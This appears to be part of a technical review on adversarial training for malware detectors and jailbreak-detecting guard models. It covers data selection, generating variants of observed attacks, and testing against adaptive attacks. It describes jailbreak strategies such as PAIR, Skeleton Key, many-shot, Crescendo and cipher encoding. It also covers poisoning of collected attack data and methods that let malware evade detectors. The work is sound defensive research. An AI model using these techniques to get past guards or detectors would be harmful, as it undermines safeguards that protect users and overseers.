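The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with TRADES as the base method. Both pruning methods kept 30% of the data. Bullet-Train, an earlier method, keeps all the data but varies how much attack computation each image gets.

| Method | Unmodified images | AutoAttack | Speed |
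|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES on all data | 82.7% | 49.1% | 1× |
| Bullet-Train | 84.6% | 47.9% | 2.2× |
| Adv-GLISTER | 77.6% | 41.6% | 3.5× |
| Adv-GRAD-MATCH | 75.7% | 42.2% | 3.0× |

According to the abstract, pruning can match or exceed the robustness of full training, but in this comparison it lost about 7 points of robustness and 5 to 7 points of accuracy on unmodified images. When Losch and colleagues attacked 30% of the images and kept the rest unmodified, accuracy on unmodified images rose slightly and accuracy under attack fell by 5.7 points. The attacks and training methods differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that dropping the unattacked data is a poor way to save time. Training on an unmodified malware file takes far less computation than attacking it.

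Another drawback of gradient matching for malware is that computing the target gradient requires an attacked version of every file in the dataset, and the defender can make only a few. Adv-GLISTER is more practical because it needs attacks on a validation set instead. Selecting examples by loss is simpler, but Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which a random subset beat loss-based pruning on accuracy, robustness and training time.

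Bullet-Train offers a more useful idea, because it more than doubled training speed and lowered robustness by only about one point. A malware defender could similarly attack every selected file briefly and save longer attacks for files whose scores end up close to the threshold.

### Can there be too many attacked examples?

An early result suggests that a defender should use very few attacked examples. Grosse and colleagues trained neural networks on DREBIN features and attacked them by adding entries to an app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components. They then trained each network a little more on 20, 100 or 250 attacked apps mixed with benign ones.

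For a network trained on batches with 30% malware, retraining with 100 attacked apps cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 67%. With 250, the rate rose to 79%, higher than without retraining. A network trained with 40% malware showed the same pattern. But with 50% malware, smaller numbers of attacked apps made almost no difference, and 250 lowered the rate from 69% to 68%. Podschwadt and Takabi say that using more than 100 examples left the network more vulnerable, but they don't mention this exception.

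How Grosse and colleagues retrained the networks probably explains more than the number 100 does. They made all the attacked apps against the original network, trained on them in a single batch, and then attacked the retrained network again. The network therefore never trained on attacks against its new weaknesses. The batch also appears to have contained no unmodified malware. Grosse and colleagues say the process should ideally be repeated, with new attacks each time.

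Podschwadt and Takabi made attacks throughout training instead, and the success rate of the attack from Grosse and colleagues then fell from 100% to 27.5%. Their dataset had only 398 apps, so the test covered about 50 malicious ones. An attack that removed suspicious features instead of adding harmless ones still succeeded every time.

Other malware studies have used far more than 100 attacked examples without this problem, but the share of examples that are attacked still matters. Labaca-Castro and colleagues lost most of the ordinary detection when they attacked all instead of half of the malware in feature space. GreedyBlock did well with only one altered program per batch.

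When a defender has few attacked programs, giving them a large share of each batch also means repeating each one many times. Suppose a defender has 7,000 attacked programs and trains for 55,000 batches, as in one pass of the 2023 experiments. With four attacked programs per batch, each one appears about 31 times, and the detector may memorise it. With one per batch, each appears about eight times. A defender with few attacked programs therefore has reason to start with a low share and raise it only while robustness to new attacks improves and ordinary detection does not get worse.

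### Realism, strength and the type of detector

The most extensive malware study of these choices is *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024). Using a testing framework called Rubik, they trained more than 1,000 Android detectors over six months. They compared linear support vector machines, decision trees and deep neural networks, as well as two kinds of features. DREBIN features form a very long list that is mostly zeros, while RAMDA features form a shorter, denser one.

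The training examples came from two feature-space attacks, which do not have to produce a working app. PGD produces examples that the model misclassifies with high confidence. JSMA changes the most influential features one at a time and produces examples that fool the model by a smaller margin. The detectors were then tested against two realistic attacks: PK-Greedy, which uses full knowledge of the model, and EvadeDroid, which uses none.

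Undefended models differ in how robust they are, so Bostani and colleagues report how much of the possible improvement each detector achieved:

$$R_{\text{rel}}=\frac{R_h-R_v}{100-R_v}\times 100$$

The robust accuracy, in per cent, is $R_v$ before adversarial training and $R_h$ after it. A detector whose robust accuracy rises from 40% to 70% has made half of the possible improvement, so its score is 50.

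The weaker JSMA examples did better than the stronger PGD examples in half of the comparisons (120 of 240). JSMA often protected neural networks better, while PGD better protected linear models on DREBIN features but made them worse at ordinary detection. This is some of the most direct evidence from malware that training examples don't need to be as damaging as possible.

**Realism.** Realistic examples mostly preserved ordinary detection, as the next table of F1 scores shows. The PK-Greedy column is for training on realistic examples.

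| Model and features | No adversarial training | PGD | JSMA | PK-Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, DREBIN | 88.9 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| Linear model, DREBIN | 86.1 | 72.6 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| Decision tree, DREBIN | 81.4 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| Neural network, RAMDA | 82.8 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| Linear model, RAMDA | 71.3 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 70.9 |
| Decision tree, RAMDA | 79.5 | 63.8 | 72.3 | 77.5 |

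A neural network trained on PK-Greedy examples with DREBIN features gained 63.6% robust accuracy against PK-Greedy but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid. The same kind of network trained on JSMA examples gained 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid. The unrealistic JSMA examples prepared this model better for an unseen realistic attack, and they did not harm its ordinary detection.

Training on realistic examples gave broader protection with the denser RAMDA features than with DREBIN features. With RAMDA features, training on EvadeDroid made neural networks and decision trees robust to both realistic attacks. A linear model trained on EvadeDroid gained 31.7% in robustness against PK-Greedy with RAMDA features and 0.5% with DREBIN features. RAMDA has fewer features, so two attacks are more likely to use the same ones.

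Bostani and colleagues support this explanation by counting how often each feature changed in the training examples and in the later attack. In the cases they examined where robustness carried over well, the same features often changed in both. A defender can make the same comparison with a few dozen examples of another attack before generating the rest of the training examples.

Bostani and colleagues varied the share of malware they attacked from 10% to 100%. As the share rose, neural networks often became more robust with little loss in ordinary detection performance. Linear models also became more robust, but their F1 scores fell sharply. The recommendation is to start with a small share and increase it while monitoring robustness and ordinary detection, and to avoid attacking all the malware when the model is linear.

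Small differences between these detectors may be due to chance. When the limit on changed features rose from 50 to 55 and then to 60, the robust accuracy of one decision tree fell from 58.1% to 18.8% and then rose to 49.2%. The study recommends fixing the random seed in large experiments instead of repeating each run, so it gives little idea of how much a result would vary between runs. F1 scores don't show the false positive rate, which a defender would need to measure separately.

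### Spending 1,000 CPU-hours

Suppose a defender has 1,000 hours of processor time and wants to use full displacement attacks on Windows malware. At the average of 487 seconds that Lucas and colleagues measured, the budget buys

$$\frac{1{,}000\times 3{,}600}{487}\approx 7{,}400$$

attacks, enough for 10.6% of the 69,743 eligible files. Testing has to come out of the same budget. Five attacks on each of 100 held-out programs take about 68 hours, which leaves roughly 6,900 attacks for training. Assume that the malware falls into 50 families, each with enough eligible files that the detector now catches.

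In **one broad round**, the defender attacks 6,900 different programs once each, choosing 138 at random from every family. All the attacks target the original detector, so they can run in parallel before training starts. This gives the greatest variety of programs and suits models such as decision trees, which the defender has to retrain from scratch. But every example exposes a weakness of the original detector, and training may move that weakness elsewhere.

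**Three smaller rounds.** The defender first attacks 2,500 programs, 50 from each family, and trains on them. In each of the next two rounds, 2,200 attacks target the updated detector. The first 1,000 go equally to all families, 20 each, and show where attacks still succeed. The other 1,200 follow the success rates. If $s_g$ is the success rate in family $g$, the family's total for the round is

$$n_g = 20 + 1{,}200\,\frac{s_g}{\sum_h s_h}$$

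If the average success rate is 10%, the rates of the 50 families add up to 5. A family with a 30% success rate then gets 92 attacks, and one with a 2% rate gets 25. The minimum of 20 matters because such small samples give only a rough estimate. In a family with a true rate of 10%, 20 attacks usually produce zero to four successes.

The three rounds are probably the better choice for a neural network. They keep most of the variety and correct the main fault in the retraining by Grosse and colleagues, who never attacked the updated network before training again. However, no study has compared the two plans on malware with the same budget. The later rounds will also complete fewer attacks than planned, because attacks on a more robust detector run longer before they succeed or fail.

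Under either plan, the defender can cover more files by shortening the attack, which Lucas and colleagues found works in most cases. A single pass takes 28 seconds per file, so attacking all 69,743 files once would take 542 hours. For displacement, the defender should therefore consider shorter attacks before deciding which 90% of the files to leave out. Choosing files carefully matters more for attacks that don't work well when shortened.

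## Extending a handful of observed attacks

A defender with an attack tool can make more examples by spending more computing time. Sometimes the defender has only the attacks themselves, such as a few jailbreak prompts from a chat log or five samples of a new malware family, and no tool that produces more. The usual response is to generate variants of the observed attacks and train on those:

1. Collect the observed attacks and record the type of each. Before generating anything, set aside every attack of at least one type for testing.
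2. Build a generator. Either show a large language model an observed attack and ask for similar ones, or train a smaller model on the whole collection.
3. Generate variants that use the same trick for different purposes, such as other harmful requests.
4. Filter the variants. Remove any that are no longer harmful, then remove near-copies.
5. Retrain the detector on the observed attacks, the variants and plenty of benign data.
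6. Reset the alarm threshold and test the detector on the attacks set aside.

Published experiments cover parts of this procedure, and they disagree about how many observed attacks it needs.

### One example of each jailbreak

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tests the procedure on chatbots protected by a guard, a separate model that reads each prompt and blocks it if it looks harmful. Attackers use six known jailbreak strategies. The defender finds a few successful prompts after the attacks and has to update the guard quickly. The researchers ran every strategy on three separate sets of 100 harmful requests, one to supply the observed examples and two for testing.

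To make variants, they gave a language model with 70 billion parameters one observed prompt. The model summarised the strategy, then wrote a new prompt that used it for a different harmful request. They made 1,000 attempts per strategy, so six observed prompts grew into about 6,000. They compared five ways to use the results:

- Guard fine-tuning trains the guard further on the attacks and an equal number of benign prompts.
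- Regex has a language model write text patterns that match the attacks, and blocks any prompt that fits one.
- Embedding trains a simple classifier on a numerical summary of each prompt.
- Guard few-shot shows the guard the five most similar known attacks before it judges a prompt.
- Defense prompt adds a reminder about ethical principles to the end of the user's prompt.

Guard fine-tuning worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut attack success by an average factor of more than 240 on the known strategies and more than 15 on new variants of them. Regex also cut success on known strategies by a factor of more than 15, but it lost much more of its effect on new variants than guard fine-tuning did, probably because text patterns depend on particular wording.

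The next table shows what counted as a new variant.

| Strategy | Observed form | New variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request until it works | Also translates or misspells words and inserts random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks for a warning label in place of a refusal | Also tells the chatbot to begin by agreeing |
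| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads a conversation gradually to a forbidden topic | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request in a Caesar cipher or number codes | Uses Morse code |

Some of these changes are substantial, but each one modifies a strategy the guard had already trained on. Peng and colleagues never withheld a whole strategy from training. They also fixed the variants in advance, so no attacker adapted to the updated guard.

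The generated variants made guard fine-tuning much more effective. When the researchers instead filled a training set of the same size with repeated copies of the observed prompts, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3% for the full set of variants. The size of the generator mattered less. Going from the weakest to the strongest model, in a range from 8 to 405 billion parameters, cut attack success by about 40%, and the improvement was not steady.

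Fine-tuning the guard only slightly increased refusals of harmless prompts. That result may be optimistic, because the benign training and test prompts both came from the WildChat collection, which the original guard had probably never trained on.

### Imitating human attackers

A harder test is whether variants of old attacks help defend against new attacks that people think of later. Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* using ANLI, a collection of reasoning questions that people wrote to fool language classifiers. Each question gives a passage and a claim, and the classifier has to decide whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. People wrote the claims in three rounds, targeting stronger classifiers in the later rounds.

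The researchers started from a classifier trained on all 16,900 human examples from round 1. They added generated examples based on that round and tested the result on all three rounds. Their generators were versions of T5, a language model they chose because it was about as good at the task as the classifier, so any improvement would come from the imitation and not from a more capable model.

Direct imitation trains the generator to write a claim when given a passage and the desired label. The other method, ICE, adds a small classifier that steers each new word towards the correct label. ICE often recombines phrases from old attacks. For example, it combined a claim about population growth in Nassau County with one about the Crystal Mountain resort to produce a claim that Crystal Mountain's population had grown.

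The table gives the classifier's accuracy on each round. The last column shows how many of 100 generated examples had the correct label when the researchers checked them by hand.

| Added training examples | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% | 51% |
| Direct imitation | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% | 39% |
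| ICE | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% | 78% |

Training on imitations of human attacks improved accuracy on later rounds, though accuracy remained low for a task where random guessing scores 33%. Training on examples from TextFooler, a standard tool that replaces important words with similar ones, lowered accuracy on rounds 1 and 2, even though its correctly labelled examples fooled the starting classifier 98% of the time, compared with 87% for direct imitation and 88% for ICE. This is further evidence that the most successful attack need not produce the best training data.

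Direct imitation helped even though the label column shows that most of its labels were wrong, and the researchers say they do not know why. A malware defender should not assume that wrong labels are harmless, since mislabelled attacks made detectors much easier to evade in the experiments described earlier. Results were weaker on a second task, detecting hate speech. ICE improved the score on later rounds by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the uncertainty in the measurements, and direct imitation did not improve it at all.

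Sinha and colleagues then gave the direct-imitation generator fewer human examples, but it still produced 10,000 new ones each time. The table shows how many percentage points the generated data added to or subtracted from the classifier's accuracy.

| Human examples given to the generator | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −11.1 | −4.7 | −0.5 |
| 200 | −9.9 | −4.4 | +0.1 |
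| 500 | −7.0 | −1.7 | +3.2 |
| 1,024 | −1.4 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| All 16,900 | +4.1 | +6.6 | +10.7 |

The experiment varied only the number of examples given to the generator. With about 1,000, accuracy rose on both later rounds. With 500, it rose on one and fell on the other, and with fewer, the generated data mostly lowered accuracy. The classifier had trained on all 16,900 human examples in every case, so the table doesn't show that a defender who has only 1,000 would get the same benefit.

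### Why one example can be enough in one case and 500 too few in another

The two results are compatible because the two models used the observed examples differently. The 70-billion-parameter model could already write role-play, code and ciphers, and one prompt indicated which trick to use. T5 had to learn how people mislead a classifier from the examples.

The attacks also differed in variety. In the jailbreak benchmark, one example of each strategy covered all six strategies by design. Human writers use many tricks that nobody has sorted into types. Suppose there are $K$ equally common tricks and the defender collects $n$ attacks at random. The expected share of tricks that appear at least once is

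$$1-\left(1-\frac1K\right)^n$$

If $K$ is 300, 100 attacks cover 28% of the tricks, 500 cover 81% and 1,000 cover 96%. The value 300 is only illustrative, but the example shows why a defender should count the types of attack observed as well as the total number of attacks.

The starting points and tests also differed. The guard had no previous training on the six strategies, so even repeated copies of one prompt helped it. The ANLI classifier had already trained on every attack the generator imitated, and poor imitations could easily make it worse. Its test attacks came from people trying to beat newer models, whereas the guard was tested on variants of jailbreak strategies in its training set.

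Finally, it is easier to keep the label correct when rewording a jailbreak than when rewording an ANLI claim. A reworded jailbreak is still an attack if it asks for something harmful, but a small change to an ANLI claim can turn a contradiction into a supported statement.

A defender with one clear example of a repeatable attack can reasonably try using a capable language model to generate more. If the attacks vary and the generator has to learn from them, a few hundred examples may not be enough.

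### Phantomware

Malware is harder to extend this way because each variant has to run, and Rullo argues that some malicious programs may have no working variant that evades the detector. But only 1.7% of the samples in Rullo's tests resisted all eleven attacks described earlier. The larger problem was that the number of variants was unpredictable, ranging from a handful for some families to more than a hundred for others.

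Phantomware avoids the search by generating no programs. The detector, a version of MalConv, turns each file into a list of 128 numbers before its last layer decides whether the file is malicious. Phantomware generates lists of this kind directly. It begins with the lists of real benign files and moves them towards the new malware family:

$$\tilde m = g+\alpha\,\Delta,\qquad \Delta_i = w_i\,(\mu_{M,i}-\mu_{G,i})$$

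In this formula, $g$ is the list of numbers for one benign file, and $\mu_M$ and $\mu_G$ are the averages for the family's known samples and for the selected benign files. The weight $w_i$ is largest for numbers that differ a lot between the two groups and vary little within each. The step size $\alpha$ is a random value between 0.1 and 1, so some results stay close to the benign file and others move further away. The formula works even with a single malware sample, because most of the variety comes from the benign files.

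Rullo chose 1,000 benign files close to the malware and about 1,000 more from the outer edges of the benign data. A disguised program might end up in either region. Rullo then trained only the detector's last layer, using real files and 50 generated lists, all of the lists labelled malicious.

Rullo imitated a new campaign by training MalConv on five samples of one family and large numbers from the others, then testing it on the family's ten most recent samples. Across the 57 families, the original detector caught 510 of 570 test samples, and Phantomware raised this to 558. Generating the data took about six minutes per family, compared with nearly eleven hours for the eleven attacks.

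False alarms also rose, from below 1% to between 1% and 8%, and 8% is 80 times the rate Lucas and colleagues allowed in their tests. Rullo does not compare the detectors at the same false positive rate, so some of the improvement may come from labelling more files malicious. Another of Rullo's tests supports this suspicion, because moving the benign files towards a randomly chosen other family worked as well or better for 9 of the 23 families that the original detector had trouble with. Knowing the particular family helped with the other 14.

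Retraining on the programs from the eleven attacks worked about as well as retraining with Phantomware, except on five families. Both methods raised false alarms, though retraining on the attacks' programs raised slightly more on average. Phantomware's main advantages are therefore speed and a guaranteed supply of training data. The detector retrained with Phantomware also caught 96% of adversarial programs, but these were made to attack the original MalConv, not the retrained detector.

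### When copies pass for diversity

A large set of variants can contain very little new information. In Rullo's experiments, the original detector caught only one of ten test samples from a family called Vflooder. It caught all ten after retraining on five programs from an attack that extends the file header, but only four after retraining on 49 programs from an attack that shifts file sections. The 49 programs lay close together in a map of the detector's internal representation, while the more useful ones lay further from the original samples. With Phantomware, 500 generated lists likewise worked no better than 50.

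Similarly, a set of prompts can be more repetitive than it looks. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, examined a released set of suffix attacks and found that the prompts shared an underlying request and differed mainly in their suffixes. A detector that learned to recognise the request would do well on them without learning anything about suffixes. The researchers built a replacement set with 850 different requests.

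Filtering by exact wording misses this kind of repetition. A better filter groups the variants by observed attack, by trick and by harmful request, then limits how many come from each group. For malware, the defender can also compare the detector's internal representations of the programs and drop programs whose representations are nearly identical.

Labels need a separate check. Peng and colleagues found many variants that had lost the original attack or its purpose, and they describe no step for removing them. One was meant to ask for bomb-making instructions but instead asked how to build an emergency warning device from household items. Training on that prompt as an attack teaches the guard to block a harmless question. Reading a random sample of 100 variants, as Sinha and colleagues did, takes little work and shows roughly how common such errors are.

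### Holding out whole families

If a defender generates 1,000 variants of one prompt and splits them at random into training and test sets, a detector can score almost perfectly on the test by recognising the wording they share. The high score can hide how repetitive the variants are. The defender should therefore split the data by attack family before generating variants, so that no attack related to a test attack is used in training.

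Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much a stricter split between training and test data changes a detector's results. The detector was a simple classifier that used a language model's internal activity to separate harmful prompts from benign ones. Fomin took about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and first split them at random, then repeatedly left one whole dataset out of training and tested on it. The results were reported as AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random benign one.

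The AUC on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 0.996 with random splits to 0.912 with whole datasets left out. On three other language models, it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. The loss varied widely between datasets, with accuracy falling from 94.5% to 69.1% on one but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

The datasets were easy to tell apart. A classifier could identify which one a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, so a detector could learn that prompts in a certain format are usually malicious. To look for such shortcuts, Fomin checked how each feature's weight $w_j$ changed when dataset $i$ was missing from training:

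$$r_j=\min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A value near 1 means that the feature matters whichever dataset is left out. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out, and 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights lost at least half. Removing those 14 barely changed the AUC because other features replaced them, so Fomin does not conclude that the 14 caused the drop. Seven standard remedies, including giving some examples more weight, did not close the gap either.

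Leaving out a dataset is an easier test than leaving out an attack family if another dataset in the training data uses the same method. A defender with six jailbreak strategies could train a guard on five, test it on the sixth, and repeat this for each strategy. This would show how the guard handles a new strategy before anyone has captured an example of it. The rapid response benchmark did not measure this.

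Training on fewer attack families does not always reduce performance. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a jailbreak defence that selects and rescales a few of a language model's attention heads, the parts that decide which earlier words to use. The defence rejected an average of 96.6% of attacks after training on three kinds of harmful prompt, and between 96.4% and 98.3% after training on only one. Even training on plain harmful requests with no jailbreak gave 96.4%. This is probably because the language model could already recognise harmful requests, so the defence needed few examples to use that ability. A detector that starts with less knowledge has more to learn from each family. The averages may also hide weak results on individual attacks.

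### Use on deployed systems

Companies now use versions of this approach in their products. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes classifiers that monitor conversations with its models and block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Anthropic trained them on synthetic harmful and harmless conversations. It expects people to keep finding new jailbreaks, and looks for them by reviewing conversations afterwards with slower classifiers, paying people up to $26,000 for reporting jailbreaks, and using firms that monitor criminal forums.

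According to Anthropic, adjusting the classifiers to fix a weakness often takes 1 to 10 days. Attacks that expose a more basic flaw may require a new kind of defence, which takes weeks to months. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an example of the slower route. After further testing revealed two classes of attack on the previous generation of classifiers, the researchers built a system that was more robust, used less computation and raised fewer false alarms.

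In December 2025, OpenAI described a similar response loop for the agent in its Atlas web browser. OpenAI's automated attack search had found a new class of prompt injection, and the company responded with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards. Because the first examples came from its own search, the company did not have to wait for an attacker to use them.

These cases show that fast retraining is practical, but they do not replicate the one-example experiment. The companies combined retraining with other safeguards, and an update that blocks a reported attack may not block a different one. Peng and colleagues also point out that speed helps less when a single successful attack can do serious harm.

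Attacks collected from users can be poisoned. *Rapid Poison* found that attackers can plant material in them that corrupts the retrained classifier, making it block harmless prompts or miss real jailbreaks. A defender should treat collected attacks as untrusted data, check the variants made from them, and test each updated classifier on trusted benign and malicious examples before releasing it.

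## Testing the trained detector against stronger adaptive attacks

A detector usually does well against the attack it was trained on, but that is weak evidence of how it will handle a stronger one. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) hardened an Android malware detector against a standard attack until that attack succeeded only 7.8% of the time. A different attack, choosing from the same set of edits, evaded the same detector 77.4% of the time, a weakness that testing with only the standard attack would have missed.

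### A test procedure

The defender should set aside some malware and benign files before training and use them only for testing. The tests then run from the easiest attack to the hardest:

1. **The training attack on new samples.** Run the attack with its training settings on malware the detector has never seen. Make every example against the trained detector, because examples made against the original one only show whether training fixed the old weaknesses.
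2. **The same attack with more steps and a larger allowance.** Raise one at a time, to see which of them matters. Add steps until the success rate levels off, and enlarge the allowed change up to whatever limit a real attacker would face.
3. **Attack types held out of training.** Include one that makes a different kind of change and one that needs no gradients.
4. **An adaptive attack on the trained model.** Whoever designs it should know the whole defence.

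Each attack should also be run on the original detector. If it fails there, its failure against the trained detector is not evidence that the training helped. A program counts as evading if any of the attacks gets it past the detector, since a real attacker needs only one that works.

The false alarm rate has to stay fixed across these tests. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, Ling, Wu and colleagues (2024) attacked MalConv with MalGuise, a tool that rewrites Windows programs. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the attack succeeded 34% of the time. At 0.1%, which requires a higher threshold, it succeeded 97% of the time. A detector that raises more false alarms after training can therefore look more robust without having learned anything useful.

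Ordinary detection belongs in the same comparison. If a detector catches a share $t$ of unmodified malware and the attack defeats it on a share $a$ of what it catches, then against attackers who disguise everything it still catches

$$t\,(1-a)$$

Suppose one detector has $t=96\%$ and $a=30\%$, and another has $t=80\%$ and $a=20\%$. The second has the lower attack success rate, but it catches 64% of disguised malware while the first catches 67%.

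Small tests can also make a detector look more robust than it is. If all $n$ attacks in a test fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence). The upper bound is about 3% for 100 programs and 14% for 20.

### Designing the adapted attack

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past all thirteen published defences they examined. The inventors of nearly all thirteen had already tried adaptive attacks themselves, but had often reused an attack from some earlier defence without changing it to suit their own. Much of the advice that came out of this work also applies to malware detectors:

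- Start with the simplest attack and add complexity only when it fails. It is easier to work out why a simple attack failed.
- Attack the whole system. If the detector cleans files before reading them, the attack should take the cleaning into account.
- Look for the part that the defence depends on. Defeating that part alone may be enough.
- Check that the quantity the attack optimises really leads to evasion. Some attacks can reach their mathematical goal without fooling the model.
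- Try several search methods. One of the thirteen defences kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input then made the output jump, so gradients gave no useful direction. Against some defences, an attack that only observes the model's outputs works better than one that uses gradients.

Testers have to design an adaptive attack for each defence, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen. If an adaptive attack fails, that shows only that the people who tried it didn't find one that worked.

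Tramèr and colleagues warn that a model will not resist strong attacks if the attack used in training fails to find adversarial examples reliably. The warning applies to attacks that miss the detector's weakness, which can happen when a defence obscures it. Single-pass displacement attacks usually find that weakness, so they are weak in a different sense.

### What the results mean

| Result | Likely explanation | What to do next |
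|---|---|---|
| The training attack still works on new samples | The detector memorised its examples, or training moved the weakness elsewhere | Attack more programs, using the current detector |
| More steps make the attack work again | Training made the weakness harder to find without removing it | Include some longer attacks in training |
| A larger allowance makes the attack work again | The protection holds only up to a certain size of change | Check whether real attackers face that limit |
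| Only held-out attacks work | Training corrected only the features that its own attack used | Add the successful attack to training and hold out another |
| Only the adapted attack works | The defence obstructs standard attacks, but the weakness remains | Train on the adapted attack, then design a new one |
| A query attack beats one with full knowledge of the model | The full-knowledge attack probably has a fault | Repair it before drawing any conclusion |
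| Every attack fails, but ordinary detection has dropped | The detector has lost useful features along with the exploitable ones | Use fewer attacked examples or more benign files |

### Rerunning the training attack

MalGuise attacks malware detectors by moving a function call in a program to a new place and connecting the two places with jump instructions. It then adds filler instructions that don't change what the program does. By default, it searches for a sequence of up to six such edits, guided only by the detector's score. In a sandbox, more than 91% of a sample of its successful variants behaved like the original malware.

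Ling and colleagues retrained three detectors on examples generated by MalGuise, then ran the attack again. The figures before retraining are for a 1% false alarm rate.

| Detector | What it reads | Success before retraining | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalGraph | Function calls and control flow | 97.5% | 55.3% |
| Magic | Control flow (the order in which code can run) | 99.3% | 83.1% |
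| MalConv | Raw bytes | 97.8% | 50.7% |

Retraining helped somewhat and barely changed ordinary detection, but the attack still succeeded at least half the time. One likely reason is that the edits can take almost unlimited forms. MalGuise can move any call in the program, and a set of grammar rules generates endless varieties of filler. Training on some combinations may do little to help the detector recognize the rest.

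These figures also come from a single retraining. Other researchers who attacked and retrained repeatedly got much lower attack success rates, so the figures do not show the best that adversarial training could do against MalGuise.

### Giving the attack more time

The clearest evidence on search time comes from text. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies models that score text, including those search engines use to rank passages. The attacker edits an irrelevant passage until it ranks first for a query. The simplest attack inserts, deletes and swaps characters or words. At each step it tries many edits, keeps the most promising edited passages and continues from those.

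They trained a search model on single edits of this kind, then attacked it with two search budgets.

| Search budget | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| 128 steps, 64 candidates per step | 72.2% | 9.3% |
| 512 steps, 256 candidates per step | 99.7% | 78.0% |

With the small search budget, training appears to stop nearly nine in ten of the attacks that used to work, but it stops about two in ten when the search can try 16 times as many candidates.

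Training raised the average number of attack steps from 63 to 263, counting each failed attack as 512 steps. A defender should therefore report the effort an attack needs as well as its success rate. The extra effort may matter a lot if the attacker has to send every attempt to a server that limits queries, but very little if the attacker has a copy of the model.

Weak training examples do not always give way like this. The malware detectors trained on shortened displacement attacks held up well against full-length ones.

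### Allowing larger changes

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, tested how much protection depends on the number of changes an attacker may make. Their sigma-binary attack looks for the smallest set of DREBIN features that it can switch to make an Android app look benign. Counting switched features gives a whole number, which has no useful gradient, so the attack replaces the count with

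$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to feature $i$ and $\sigma$ is a small positive constant. Each term is 0 for an unchanged feature and close to 1 for a feature that has clearly changed. The sum therefore behaves like a count, but gradient steps can reduce it. Because the result contains fractions, the attack then rounds features to 0 or 1, starting with the largest changes, and stops as soon as the detector is fooled.

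The table shows how often the attack succeeded against each detector when the attacker had full knowledge of it. The last column gives the share of benign apps that each detector wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | Unlimited changes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | 3.1% |
| Trained on gradient-sign attacks | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% | 6.5% |
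| Trained on a mixture of attacks | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% | 9.6% |
| PAD-SMA | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% | 10.4% |

Adversarial training forced attackers to change more features. The median number changed in a successful attack rose from 4 without a defence to 30 for the detector trained on a mixture. With no limit on changes, the training gave almost no protection. The comparison also overstates the benefit of training, because the trained detectors raised two to three times as many false alarms as the undefended one.

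In another respect, the test is too harsh on the detectors, because the attack edits feature lists and Jafari and Shameli-Sendi did not report building a working app for each successful list, as a real attacker would have to. The success rate with unlimited changes is therefore best read as a sign of how much weakness remains, while the columns for 10 and 50 changes better indicate how hard that weakness is to exploit.

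The same experiments show how easily a poor test attack can make a defence look strong. One version of PGD fooled the detector trained on a mixture only 32.8% of the time, compared with 96.6% for sigma-binary. PAD-SMA, which combines adversarial training with a second model that detects signs of manipulation, had kept its accuracy above 83% under 15 attacks in earlier tests. Changing the rounding method raised an existing attack's success rate against PAD-SMA from 8.3%, with the better of two common methods, to 36.8% with the new one.

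### Trying attacks and edits that training left out

The detector in the opening example came from an experiment with seven Android detectors. Two attacks modified malicious apps by inserting code chosen from 3,143 pieces taken from benign apps. The greedy attack, a version of one that Pierazzi and colleagues developed, picks the pieces that most reduce the detector's score for each app. The other, REPLICANT, uses reinforcement learning. It practises on many malicious apps and learns by trial and error, receiving a reward whenever an insertion lowers the score.

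McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors with one attack or the other over 15 rounds of attack and retraining. They then ran both attacks again with full knowledge of the hardened detectors. The table gives average success rates.

| Attack used in training | Success of REPLICANT | Success of the greedy attack |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Greedy attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training on REPLICANT protected the detector better than greedy training did against both attacks, including the greedy attack, which it had never used. It also reduced ordinary performance slightly more. In the first month of testing, the average F1 score fell from 80.4 to 74.8 after REPLICANT training and to 77.3 after greedy training. The detectors may differ in their false alarm rates, which could account for part of the difference in robustness.

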